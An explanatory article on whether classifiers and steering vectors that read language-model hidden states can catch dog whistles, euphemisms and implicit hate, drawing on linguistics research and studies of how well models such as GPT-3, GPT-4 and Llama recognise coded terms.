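# Can controls that read or steer a model's internal states catch coded and context-dependent harm?

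## Coded harm and controls that read a model's internal states

Coded language is wording whose harmful meaning readers infer from shared knowledge or context rather than from the ordinary sense of the words. It includes dog whistles, which sound ordinary to most people but carry a second meaning for a particular audience. Moderators of online platforms can often spot open hate by its slurs, insults and threats, which coded language lacks. Newer controls use the numbers that a language model (a program that writes text by predicting one word after another) computes while it processes a text. Some use these numbers to classify the text, and others change them to alter what the model writes next.

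The word "cosmopolitan" is an old example of the difficulty. A guidebook that calls Trieste a cosmopolitan port means that people of many nations have lived there. In January 1949 *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party, accused a group of theatre critics of "rootless cosmopolitanism". The phrase became code for "Jewish", as the historian Wendy Goldman recounts in The Conversation's *Stalin’s postwar terror targeted Soviet Jews*, and dismissals followed across the arts, the sciences and the media. Soviet newspapers made the meaning clear by printing the real names of Jewish writers in parentheses after their pen names. But when the campaign began in 1946, its targets had included non-Jews such as the poet Anna Akhmatova, so a reader also had to know when the phrase was used to tell what it meant.

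A list of banned words fails on coded language however the moderator sets it up. Banning "cosmopolitan" blocks harmless uses, such as in a guidebook, while allowing it lets through antisemitic ones, such as in *Pravda*. Banning only "rootless cosmopolitan" blocks historians who write about the Soviet campaign that used the phrase, and misses anyone who drops "rootless". *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", in which "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to many readers and "Jewish" to a few. The speaker can always claim to have meant the innocent sense, which is much of the reason to use a dog whistle. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in Reddit comments and US congressional speeches, where searching for known dog whistles could not separate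 the coded uses from the innocent ones.

People who catch the coded use rely on knowledge from outside the text, such as a memory of Soviet history or a sense of who is speaking. A language model has trained on a lot of text, including history books and internet forums, and it computes its numbers for each word partly from the words around it. The reason to look inside the model is that these numbers might therefore differ between the guidebook and *Pravda* in a way that no word list can capture.

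### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update for every token, partly from the lists of other tokens, and adds it to that token's list. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

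These lists are long. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four models. The lists hold 4,096 numbers in the second smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, and 5,120 in the largest.

The word "cosmopolitan" enters a model as the same numbers whether it appears in a guidebook or in an English translation of *Pravda*. Later layers mix in the context, so the numbers then differ. Models that write text mix in only what came before, so in "Trieste, a cosmopolitan port" the hidden state at "cosmopolitan" can reflect "Trieste" but not "port". Developers of a control must therefore choose where in the text to read the hidden states. The end is a natural choice, and Tsatsos averages the hidden states of a text's last eight tokens.

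Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a larger space. A direction is a line through that space, and moving along it raises some of the numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions. Researchers have found that many properties of text appear to vary along such lines, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and treats the idea as a hypothesis. Caution seems right for hate in particular, because nothing in a model's training forces everything that people call hateful onto a single line, and coded hate may lie along a different line from slurs and threats.

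### Probes and steering vectors

The simplest way to find a direction starts from two piles of text, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs the model on every text, records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position, averages each pile, and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over the harmful examples) − (mean of h over the harmless examples)

Averaging cancels whatever varies in the same way within both piles. If both have similar shares of posts about football and taxes, the topic largely drops out of v. Any difference between the piles stays in v, whether or not it relates to harm. If every harmful example contains a slur, v captures slurs along with hatred, and the subtraction can't separate them. The score for a new text is the dot product v · h, which is the sum of each number in its hidden state h multiplied by the matching number in v. A text counts as harmful if its score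 is above some threshold, and a sensible threshold is halfway between the two piles' average scores.

A linear probe uses the same kind of score but gets its direction by training:

score = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant that shifts all scores up or down. Training adjusts w and b so that, as far as possible, harmful examples score above the threshold and harmless ones below it. In logistic regression, a standard method, the threshold is a score of zero, which corresponds to an estimated probability of harm of one half. Unlike the plain subtraction, training also accounts for variation within each group of examples, so a number that differs between the groups on average but varies widely within each tends to get less weight. Probes also need little data and computation. Tsatsos puts the requirement at a few hundred labelled examples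 and one matrix multiplication per text.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the score depends only on where the hidden state lies along w. Changes to a text can move its hidden state any distance at right angles to w without changing the score.

An accurate probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in models' layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that conclusions drawn from the mere presence of information still require care.

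Steering intervenes on the hidden state itself. While the model is writing, the operator replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. If v points from harmless to harmful, a negative α pushes the model's writing away from harm. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, show how little a steering vector requires: they run a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, scale the difference, and add it at one layer while the model continues some other text. The vector can also come from a probe. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) the mean difference and a trained probe's weight vector w are alternative choices for v, so the direction that detects a property can serve to change it.

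Instead of adding a fixed push, an operator can remove the component of h along v. This takes two steps. The operator first scales v to length one, which gives û = v / ‖v‖, and then subtracts from each hidden state as much of û as it contains:

h′ = h − (û · h) û

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) calls this method directional ablation and applies it at every token and every layer. Addition moves all hidden states by the same amount, including those that had nothing wrong with them, whereas removal leaves a state unchanged if it has no component along v. In guided decoding, a related control, an attribute classifier (a model that scores text or hidden states for one property) helps pick each next word.

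### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's hidden states had only two numbers. Harmless posts average (0, 1) and posts with open hate average (4, 1). The difference is (4, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length one. A post's score is then its first number, and the midpoint threshold is 2. The equivalent probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −2, with a threshold of zero.

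Now a coded post arrives at (0.5, 3).

| Post | Hidden state | Score | Result at threshold 2 | State after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless post | (0, 1) | 0 | passes | (0, 1) |
| Average open hate | (4, 1) | 4 | flagged | (0, 1) |
| Coded post | (0.5, 3) | 0.5 | passes | (0, 3) |

The coded post passes by a wide margin. Its second number is unusual, since both kinds of post in the building data average 1, but that number has a weight of zero. Steering fails in the same way. Removing the direction moves open hate exactly to the harmless average, but the coded post keeps the 3 that set it apart.

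Moving the threshold would not help much. At 0.4 the control would flag this post, but also every harmless post a little to the right of average. Flagging whatever looks unusual could also catch harmless posts, since a recipe in a rare dialect might land at (0, 3) too.

New examples help the control catch coded posts. Suppose the builder collects coded posts that average (0.5, 3) and makes them half of the harmful examples. The harmful average becomes (2.25, 2), the mean difference becomes (2.25, 1), and the midpoint threshold becomes about 4.03. The average open-hate post now scores 10 and the average coded post 4.125, so the control flags both, though the coded post barely passes the threshold. But if a later code puts posts at (0.5, −1), they score 0.125 and go unflagged, because the new examples covered only the first code.

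### Three conditions for success

A control that reads a model's internal states can catch a coded post by its covert meaning only if the model has learned the code, the covert meaning is present in the model's hidden state in that context, and the control's direction covers that meaning.

Saying that a model "knows" a code means only that training gave it a usable link between an expression and its covert meaning. A model trained on histories of Stalin's last years may well have such a link for "rootless cosmopolitan". It is very unlikely to have one for an expression that a forum adopted after the model's training data ended, unless the text gives enough clues.

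A model that has learned a code may not apply that knowledge when it processes a given post. It might explain the history of "cosmopolitan" correctly when asked and still process the word in a post as plain praise for a city. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the decisive fact, which may be who the speaker is or which audience the post is meant for. In the two-dimensional example, a coded post whose covert meaning is missing from the hidden state would sit at (0, 1) among the harmless posts. No probe on that hidden state could pick it out, however many examples the builder collected, because posts with identical hidden states always get identical scores.

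The post at (0.5, 3) is a failure of coverage, because the model's internal state contains the relevant information but the direction misses it. New labelled examples can help with this failure. A code that is new to the model instead requires updating the model or explaining the code in its input. Both failures give a harmful post a low score, so they look the same from outside. A correct flag can also mislead, because a coded post often contains plain hostility elsewhere, and a probe may flag it for that alone. Steering also requires that the direction influence what the model writes.

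### Measures of success

One invented example illustrates most of the usual measures. Of 100,000 posts, 100 are coded hate, and a control flags 80 of those along with 4,995 innocent posts.

- Recall is the share of harmful posts that the control flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 4,995 of 99,900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, here 80 of 5,075, or about 1.6%.
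- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either is low and here comes to about 0.03.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The precision is low mostly because coded posts are rare. If half of the 100,000 posts had been coded, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 94%, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision on a platform where such posts are rare. AUC has a different limitation, because it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. A probe can rank harmful posts above harmless ones almost perfectly and still miss nearly all the harmful ones if its operator keeps a threshold that suited other data.

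## How dog whistles, euphemisms and implicit hate carry their meaning

The outside knowledge that a listener needs differs between dog whistles, euphemisms and implicit hate, and so does how much the speaker can deny.

### Dog whistles

The term "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. In 1988 Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* described a "Dog Whistle Effect", in which small changes to a question produced very different answers because respondents heard something in it that the researchers did not. The philosopher Jennifer Saul recounts in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) how the term later came to refer mostly to deliberate manipulation by politicians.

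A common example comes from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union address, in which he said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political uplift, but many evangelical Christians recognised the words of a hymn. A listener who knew the hymn, or knew that evangelicals talk this way, could infer that Bush meant the power of Christ, or just that he was one of them. Saul allows both readings, though some Christians in her audiences thought the first would be heretical. If anyone objected, Bush could say that he had only praised the American people.

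Language Log's *Non-toxic dog whistles?* points out that a coded reference in Bush's addresses wasn't a deniable way of saying something shameful. The message was harmless, and the writer had heard the addresses more than once without noticing the reference. Detecting a coded reference is therefore a different task from detecting harm, and a probe trained for one may be poor at the other.

### Whether the covert message is part of the word's meaning

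On the simplest theory, the covert message is part of the word's meaning. The philosopher Jason Stanley proposed in 2015 that "welfare" has two conventional meanings, much as a slur does. It names a government programme, and it also conveys, without asserting, that black Americans are lazy. If Stanley were right, every use of the word would be harmful, and a list of such words would make a good detector.

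The linguist Elin McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Plenty of people know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial association, whereas nobody fully knows what a slur means without knowing that it is derogatory. Someone who says that a friend is on welfare can also coherently deny having anything against social programmes, but a speaker who uses a slur for Germans can't coherently add "I don't have anything against Germans". A defender of Stanley might say that the word has the second meaning in the intended audience's own dialect, but that would imply that members of that audience also use it that way among themselves, where they don't need a code.

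Listeners may instead infer the covert message from the ordinary meaning and their own beliefs, as Justin Khoo argued in 2017. Someone who believes that inner-city neighbourhoods are African American, and hears that people in inner cities lack a culture of work, will conclude the same about African Americans. On Khoo's theory, the speaker can deny the message because the listener supplied the linking belief. McCready objects that any phrase with the same ordinary meaning should then work equally well, but "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't. The choice of expression therefore matters, even though the covert message is not part of its conventional meaning.

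This objection matters for controls on hidden states. If a model's hidden states represent "inner city" and "downtown" almost identically because both refer to the middle of a city, they have lost the difference the audience responds to.

Listeners also look for a hidden point when a remark seems irrelevant, and Saul considers whether this could explain another of Bush's dog whistles. Bush made a point of opposing *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no black person could be a US citizen. On this explanation, listeners reason that since everyone opposes the decision, Bush must have meant something else. They conclude that he meant he opposes abortion, because anti-abortion commentators often bring up the decision. McCready replies that the remark is already relevant to people who know how abortion opponents talk. It seems irrelevant only to people who don't know the code, so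 the explanation wrongly implies that they are the ones who would look for a hidden point.

### Dog whistles as signals about the speaker

Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying* (2024), argue that a dog whistle has mainly social meaning. Some listeners learn from it what kind of person is speaking, roughly as they might from an accent, except that other listeners don't notice anything. McCready gives the mathematics. A persona is a bundle of properties, such as being for or against vaccines and for or against corporations. On hearing a message m, the listener updates the probability of each persona p by Bayes' rule:

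P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

P(p) is how likely the listener thought that persona was before hearing the message, and P(m | p) is how likely the listener thinks such a person is to use that message. Listeners can disagree about either number. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party's US presidential candidate, criticised agencies tied to "big pharma". She said she thought vaccines worked, but people across the internet called her an anti-vaxxer because "big pharma" is such a common phrase among opponents of vaccines and followers of alternative medicine.

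This example, with invented numbers, shows how the split arises. Suppose two listeners each start out 10% confident that a politician opposes vaccines. Anna thinks opponents would use the phrase 60% of the time and other politicians 5% of the time, so when she hears it she raises her estimate to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045), or about 57%. Ben thinks both kinds of politician would use the phrase equally often, so he stays at 10%.

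A speaker with a mixed audience can benefit from this. In McCready's model, the speaker's payoff depends on the speaker's own preferences among personas and on how much each listener approves of the personas they infer, summed over all listeners. Suppose Anna likes opponents of vaccines (+1) and Ben dislikes them (−1), and count only the listeners' approval. Openly opposing vaccines gives a payoff of 1 − 1 = 0. Saying "big pharma" gives 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47. If Ben learns the code and shares Anna's estimates, the payoff falls back to 0, before subtracting any penalty for getting caught.

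McCready calls a phrase that works only in this way an identifying dog whistle. With an enriching dog whistle, the persona also changes what the listener takes the sentence to mean. For example, in 2014 US Representative Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular". A listener who recognises the persona takes "inner cities" to mean African American neighbourhoods. Representative Barbara Lee called the remark a "thinly veiled racial attack", but Ryan could still say he was only talking about a place.

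*Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes Henderson and McCready's approach as Khoo's theory with social meaning added. That seems fair, since in both, listeners infer a message that no dictionary lists. The addition matters for detection because a detector then needs information about who uses a phrase as well as what it means. Even with that information, it can only estimate a speaker's views. If Anna's numbers are right, 43% of the politicians who say "big pharma" don't oppose vaccines, and treating the phrase as proof would wrongly label all of them as opponents.

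### Dog whistles that the audience doesn't notice

In the cases so far, part of the audience recognises the covert message. Saul calls these dog whistles overt, and Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024) uses the name "overt code dogwhistle". Saul contrasts them with covert dog whistles, which influence people without their noticing.

Her best evidence is an experiment that Hurwitz and Peffley published in 2005. They first asked people about racial stereotypes and the fairness of the justice system, then whether they would rather spend money on antipoverty programmes or on new prisons. For a randomly chosen half, the prisons were for "violent criminals", and for the rest they were for "violent inner city criminals". Without the words "inner city", people's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers. With those words, people with negative stereotypes of black Americans were more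 likely to favour prisons, and people with the opposite attitudes were more likely to oppose them.

This result is hard to explain by a fixed derogatory meaning, because the same two words moved people in opposite directions. Saul argues that the phrase leads people to apply their existing racial attitudes to a question where those attitudes would otherwise play no part. She concedes that the people who moved against prisons may have consciously recognized the phrase as a euphemism for "black", in which case it worked covertly on only some of those who heard it.

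Campaign data are consistent with this, though they can't rule out other causes as an experiment can. In 1988 an advertisement for George H. W. Bush told the story of Willie Horton, a black man who attacked a couple while on leave from prison. It showed Horton's photograph but never mentioned race. According to Tali Mendelberg's analysis, which Saul relies on, more exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters (those who believe, for example, that black Americans' disadvantages come mainly from a lack of effort) more likely to favour Bush. That link weakened once Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle fails once its audience recognises what the speaker intends. She admits in a footnote that she is no longer sure, since Trump's election, that an open code would fail with the same voters.

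A speaker can also use a dog whistle without intending to. Reporters replayed the Horton advertisement in stories about crime and negative campaigning, and Saul holds that these replays, which she calls amplifier dogwhistles, had the same effect as the original. She says "government spending" often works this way too, because people discussing budgets can hardly avoid the phrase.

The images shown with a text can even cancel its effect. In a study that Saul also describes, Valentino and colleagues (2002) showed people versions of a campaign advertisement that criticised "wasteful" government programmes. Racial resentment had more influence on viewers' choice of candidate after they saw the advertisement, even when its images had nothing to do with race. When the same narration ran over images that contradicted racial stereotypes, the relationship disappeared. A control given only the transcript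 would have to score every version the same.

Stanley places the harm in the word itself, while for Henderson and McCready it depends on the persona that listeners attribute to the speaker. Saul says the harm of a covert dog whistle lies largely in its effect on the audience, which varies with people's existing attitudes. The experiments count heavily against Stanley's view but not against the persona account, because that account concerns messages that some listeners recognise, whereas Saul's covert cases involve no particular message.

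### Euphemisms

A euphemism's meaning is usually clear to anyone who knows the expression. An employer who says "we had to let her go" expects the listener to understand that she lost her job. The wording is less blunt, but the employer can't plausibly deny that it refers to a dismissal. Euphemisms become codes when few people know the replacement term, as with some of the words that social media users adopt to get past moderation.

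Many euphemisms also have a literal use. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (Biyik, Barak and colleagues, 2026) studies these "potentially euphemistic terms". "Disabled" is euphemistic in a sentence about a disabled veteran who goes back to school and literal in one about a disabled firewall. An English dataset of 144 such terms has 1,841 euphemistic uses and 1,257 others, so a detector that flagged every occurrence would be wrong about 41% of the time. A detector can often tell which use is meant from the rest of the sentence, without information about the speaker.

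Recognising a euphemism requires knowing the language and its taboos. Biyik and colleagues tested whether a model trained to recognise euphemisms in Turkish or English could recognise them in the other language. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on text in 100 languages. They classed a term as overlapping if the other language had a euphemism that softened the same taboo in a similar way. For example, English "pass away" and Turkish "vefat etmek" both present death as a departure. "The birds and the bees", for sex education, has no Turkish equivalent, so they classed it as non-overlapping.

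They first trained a probe for each group on the model's final-layer hidden states, averaged over the words of the term. Then they fine-tuned the model (continued training all of its weights) on one language and tested it on the other. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test set | Probe trained on the same set | Fine-tuned on the other language's overlapping terms | Fine-tuned on the other language's non-overlapping terms |
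|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, overlapping | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Turkish, non-overlapping | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| English, overlapping | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| English, non-overlapping | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Only one of the eight transfers did better than the simple probe in the test language. Training on overlapping terms worked better for transfer from English to Turkish, but not from Turkish to English. So recognition may not transfer even when both languages have an equivalent euphemism.

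The results by topic show larger differences but are less trustworthy. Models trained on English scored an F1 of 0.90 on non-overlapping Turkish euphemisms about employment, while models trained on Turkish scored 0.36 on the English ones, which include "between jobs". But 82% of those Turkish examples were euphemistic, and Biyik and colleagues found that the English-trained models tended to choose that label. A classifier that labelled every example euphemistic would also get an F1 of 0.90 for the euphemistic class. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that they tested without any training examples, had the same bias, labelling 77% of the non-overlapping Turkish examples euphemistic when 59% were.

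Scores within one language may also be inflated, because the same term could appear in both the training and the test examples. After fine-tuning, the model reached 0.85 on overlapping English terms, up from the probe's 0.71, but it may have partly memorised how particular terms behave. Biyik and colleagues recommend keeping all examples of a term in either the training set or the test set, which would be a fairer test of whether a detector can handle a euphemism it hasn't seen.

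### Implicit hate

Implicit hate can be expressed entirely in ordinary words. Suppose someone hears that the police have arrested a thief, asks where the thief was from, and responds to the answer with "what a surprise". To take offence, a listener has to notice the sarcasm, know the stereotype about people from that country, and infer that the speaker believes it. The speaker can deny believing it by claiming that the surprise was sincere.

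A stereotype stated in plain words can be deniable too. *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* (Fus-Holmedal, 2026) discusses generic stereotypes alongside dog whistles. A generic is a general statement that doesn't specify how many members of a group it covers, such as "tourists are rude". When given a counterexample, the speaker can reply that they never meant all tourists. Fus-Holmedal adds that whether such remarks succeed depends on deniability and on the audience's biases and social and cultural background.

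Researchers who study implicit hate in English often use the Implicit Hate Corpus, also known as Latent Hatred (ElSherief and colleagues, 2021), which consists of tweets shared by online hate groups and their followers. Drawing on research in social science and language processing, ElSherief and colleagues divided implicit hate into grievance, incitement, inferiority, irony, stereotypes and threats, plus a class for everything else. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the corpus's openly hateful tweets and uses the remaining 20,391, of which 7,100 are labelled implicit hate and 13,291 not hateful.

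Wei and colleagues reasonably object that these classes don't follow a single criterion. Irony is a way of speaking, inferiority is a claim about a group, and a threat is an act, so an ironic tweet about a group's supposed inferiority belongs in two classes. More importantly for coded language, most of the labels record what a tweet conveys but not how a reader works it out. A detector could therefore miss every dog whistle and still do well on this corpus by recognising familiar stereotypes in plain words.

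The corpus's harmless tweets come from the same kind of accounts as its hateful ones, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the style of hate groups and their followers.

### Classifying codes by how readers decode them

Wei and colleagues instead sort implicit hate by rhetorical technique, into what they call codetypes. They collected candidates from Chinese studies of rhetoric and internet slang, kept the 43 that had entries in Chinese Wikipedia, and then removed those without an English counterpart and those too similar to another candidate. Ten remained. Three annotators applied them to 200 posts from a Chinese dataset, and the six most frequent, which covered about 80% of the posts, became the final list:

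- **Abbreviation:** a shortened form, such as "KKK" for the Ku Klux Klan.
- **Metaphor:** a comparison of the target with something unrelated, often an animal.
- **Irony:** words that mean something other than what they appear to, often praise intended as an insult.
- **Pun:** a harmless word that sounds like an abusive one.
- **Idiom:** a colloquial or regional phrase.
- **Argot:** an expression that people outside a particular community may not understand.

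The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The six codetypes also came from a small sample in one language, so their frequencies may not hold elsewhere. Still, giving models descriptions of the codetypes improved detection of implicit hate in both Chinese and English.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope, classifying any indirect way of expressing a sensitive meaning by how the writer hides it and how a human reader recovers it. The researchers alternated between published theories and samples of real posts until a new sample of 300 posts required no new class. They identified 11 classes and 33 subclasses. One expression can belong to several classes.

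Abbreviation, pun and metaphor each have a close counterpart among the 11 classes. Argot is close to what Firoozfar and colleagues call conventional sign reassignment, where a group gives an existing word a new meaning. Dog whistles that readers decode as words, such as "inner city", would fit there too. Irony fits less well. Its nearest class is probably semantic circumlocution, where readers infer the meaning from description or context. Other classes cover altered spellings, reversible ciphers, newly formed words, nicknames for people or organisations, emoji, and switches between languages or scripts.

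Readers need different knowledge to decode each of these classes. They can often undo an altered spelling by looking at the letters, and a cipher by applying its rule. But they can't work out from the letters in "cosmopolitan" that it means "Jewish", because only convention connects the two. A control that does well on disguised spellings may therefore fail completely on reassigned words, and an average score over both would hide the failure.

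Firoozfar and colleagues also deliberately leave intent and topic out of their scheme. That makes it easier to apply to new subjects, but the scheme then identifies only that wording is disguised, not whether it is hateful. For example, a person avoiding a filter on sexual terms can use the same mechanism as a person hiding an insult.

The test of the scheme used 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained an indirect expression. Two annotators agreed well on which posts those were (kappa 0.85) and on the class of each expression (0.79). With the scheme in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 84.3% of posts correctly, compared with 78.5% without it. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 82.2% to 83.2%. A narrower scheme, designed for disguised names in Chinese, made every model do worse than it did with no scheme. A text-only baseline that used word counts scored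 68.1% in a test that never split posts with the same keyword between the training and test data. Vocabulary therefore helps somewhat even when the particular codes are new, so a detector needs to score above 68.1% before its results can count as evidence of understanding.

### What a detector needs to know

A detector also has to take into account when a post was written. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle in which a dog whistle's usefulness depends on its sensitivity (roughly, how many of the intended listeners catch it) and its specificity (roughly, how many others miss it). Both can change as an expression spreads, so the date of a post affects what its words are likely to mean.

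| Form | Word's history | Rest of the text | Speaker | Community | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dog whistle | Which groups favour the phrase | May give no clue | Whether the persona is plausible | Who would recognise the phrase | When those groups adopted it |
| Enriching dog whistle | Its covert meaning | Whether that meaning makes sense here | Whether the persona is plausible | Who knows the covert meaning | When that meaning arose |
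| Covert dog whistle | Its past associations | Can weaken or cancel the effect, as images can | Intention not required | The audience's existing attitudes | Whether people have begun to notice |
| Familiar euphemism | Its euphemistic and literal senses | Often decisive | Seldom needed | The language and its taboos | Seldom needed |
| Argot or reassigned word | The meaning within the group | Helps if it gives clues to the topic | Whether the speaker belongs to the group | Essential | Essential for new terms |
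| Altered spelling or pun | The word it replaces | Confirms the guess | Seldom needed | Mainly the language | Seldom needed |
| Irony | Seldom needed | A clash between praise and context | The speaker's real views | Which stereotypes people share | Needed if it refers to an event |
| Stereotype in plain words | Seldom needed | Often decisive | Seldom needed | Which stereotypes people share | Seldom needed |

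## Whether language models know the codes

A control can't read a covert meaning that the model has never learned. Finding out what a model has learned takes several tests, because a model that explains a code correctly may still fail to detect it in a new post, or may detect it and still write an approving article when a user requests one.

### Explaining a code when asked

Much of the research relies on a glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled from academic work, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. It lists 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with over 1,000 variant forms. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the persona the term signals, an explanation with its source, and a real example with its speaker and context. Entries also have a register, which is formal for terms from mainstream politics or other offline settings, such as "family values", and informal for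 terms from the internet. Most of the terms also have harmless meanings, which may be more common than the covert ones.

Mendelsohn and colleagues used the glossary to test GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Each prompt asked for the meaning of one term. Some began with a definition of "dog whistle", and some asked what the term "secretly" means. One of the researchers checked all 5,760 answers by hand. The table gives the share that contained the covert meaning.

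| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of "dog whistle" | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition of "dog whistle" | 43.7% | 54.3% |

Neither hint reveals what a term means, so GPT-3 must have learned many meanings that it didn't give without the hints. Some of the improvement could be guesswork, though, because a model prompted for a hidden political meaning can name a commonly targeted group and will sometimes be right. Mendelsohn and colleagues didn't test ordinary words with the same prompts, which would have shown how often GPT-3 gives covert meanings to words that have none.

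The 8.5% figure is a reason for concern about controls on hidden states, because real posts come without hints. An operator could put a definition before every post, but even if the model then answered direct questions better, that wouldn't prove that its hidden states for the post had changed in a useful way.

GPT-3 also knew political codes (formal terms) much better than online ones (informal terms). It gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of answers about formal terms and 29.4% of answers about informal ones. When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary but only 12.9% of the informal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that it may have learned codes from extremist posts or from articles that exposed them, but their tests can't show which. If articles were the main source, a model would be unlikely to know a code that nobody had yet written about.

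Early models had similar trouble with euphemisms. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 could name what a euphemism stood for. The model was right in 33% of cases for drugs, 42% for sexual terms and 17% for weapons. The weapons data had nine categories, so random guessing would have scored about 11%.

Later models do better, especially when they see a term in use. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, could define 300 in-group terms from each of two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Experts graded the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% were correct when the prompt explained only what in-group language is, and 90.3% were correct when it gave full instructions and ten posts containing the term. For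 Stormfront, only 73.5% were correct with ten posts.

The difference probably comes from how each forum's users make their codes. Incels users often build new words from a few recurring parts, while Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. One post ended with KLASP, an old Ku Klux Klan acronym for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". This expansion got the theme of loyalty right, but the rest of the post didn't show what the letters stood for.

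Ten example posts are also more than a control usually has, because it sees one post at a time and someone has to notice a new term before anyone can collect examples. The examples can mislead, too. For one term that the forum uses as a transphobic joke, all ten posts happened to be about actual helicopters. In a few other cases, Llama refused to define a term because it was hate speech, so these refusals don't show whether it knew the meaning.

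Developers can also try to train the knowledge into the model's weights. They commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models don't reproduce it, but de Kock and colleagues point out that this may leave models poorly equipped to monitor extremist language. The team continued training XLM-T, a small multilingual model, on about nine million posts from each forum, then trained it to rate how urgently a text called for intervention. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each rating, was 64.6 without the forum posts and 68.1 with those from Incels. The gain is modest, and it is only indirect evidence about codes, since many of the texts would be alarming without them.

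### Recognising a code in use

Recognising a code in running text is harder than explaining it, because the suspicious term is no longer given in the question. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five real examples. It correctly explained "cosmopolitan" and "inner city", but fell short on three informal codes. In one of those, it missed the code and made up an explanation, but a moderator who looked only at the verdict would have counted the answer as a success because it recognised the message as white supremacist.

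Kruk and colleagues ran a larger test on 100 passages, half of which contained a dog whistle. Four models had to report whether each passage contained one, pick it out, and define it. 62 online workers did the same tasks, but chose terms and definitions from a list. The table gives accuracy for the workers and two of the models.

| Task | Online workers | GPT-4, no examples in prompt | Gemini, examples in prompt |
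|---|---|---|---|
| Report whether a dog whistle is present | 66.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Pick it out | 49.0% | 59.8% | 75.5% |
| Define it | 47.3% | 54.6% | 73.5% |

Accuracy falls as the tasks get harder, partly because the models sometimes flagged passages for provocative language that wasn't coded. The scores for presence are also less impressive than they look. Only half of the harmless passages contained a glossary term, so a word list that flagged every passage with one would have scored 75%. Both models scored higher, but not by much for a test of 100 passages.

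Kruk and colleagues got better results by telling the model each term's covert meaning. They included this in the prompt with ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it as a dog whistle. Since the answers varied from run to run, they repeated each prompt and kept only the judgements that never changed. On 124 hand-labelled examples of 13 terms, GPT-4's precision reached 96.2%, but the method missed more coded uses. This tests whether a model can apply a covert meaning in context, and gives little evidence of whether it knew the meaning beforehand.

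They then applied the method to about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congressional Record that contained a glossary term, running each prompt three times. GPT-4 consistently classified 16,550 of them as coded, and these became the Silent Signals dataset. In a manual check of 400, 85.3% were coded uses with the glossary's meaning, or 89.4% including terms with a different covert meaning. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a code directed at Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals.

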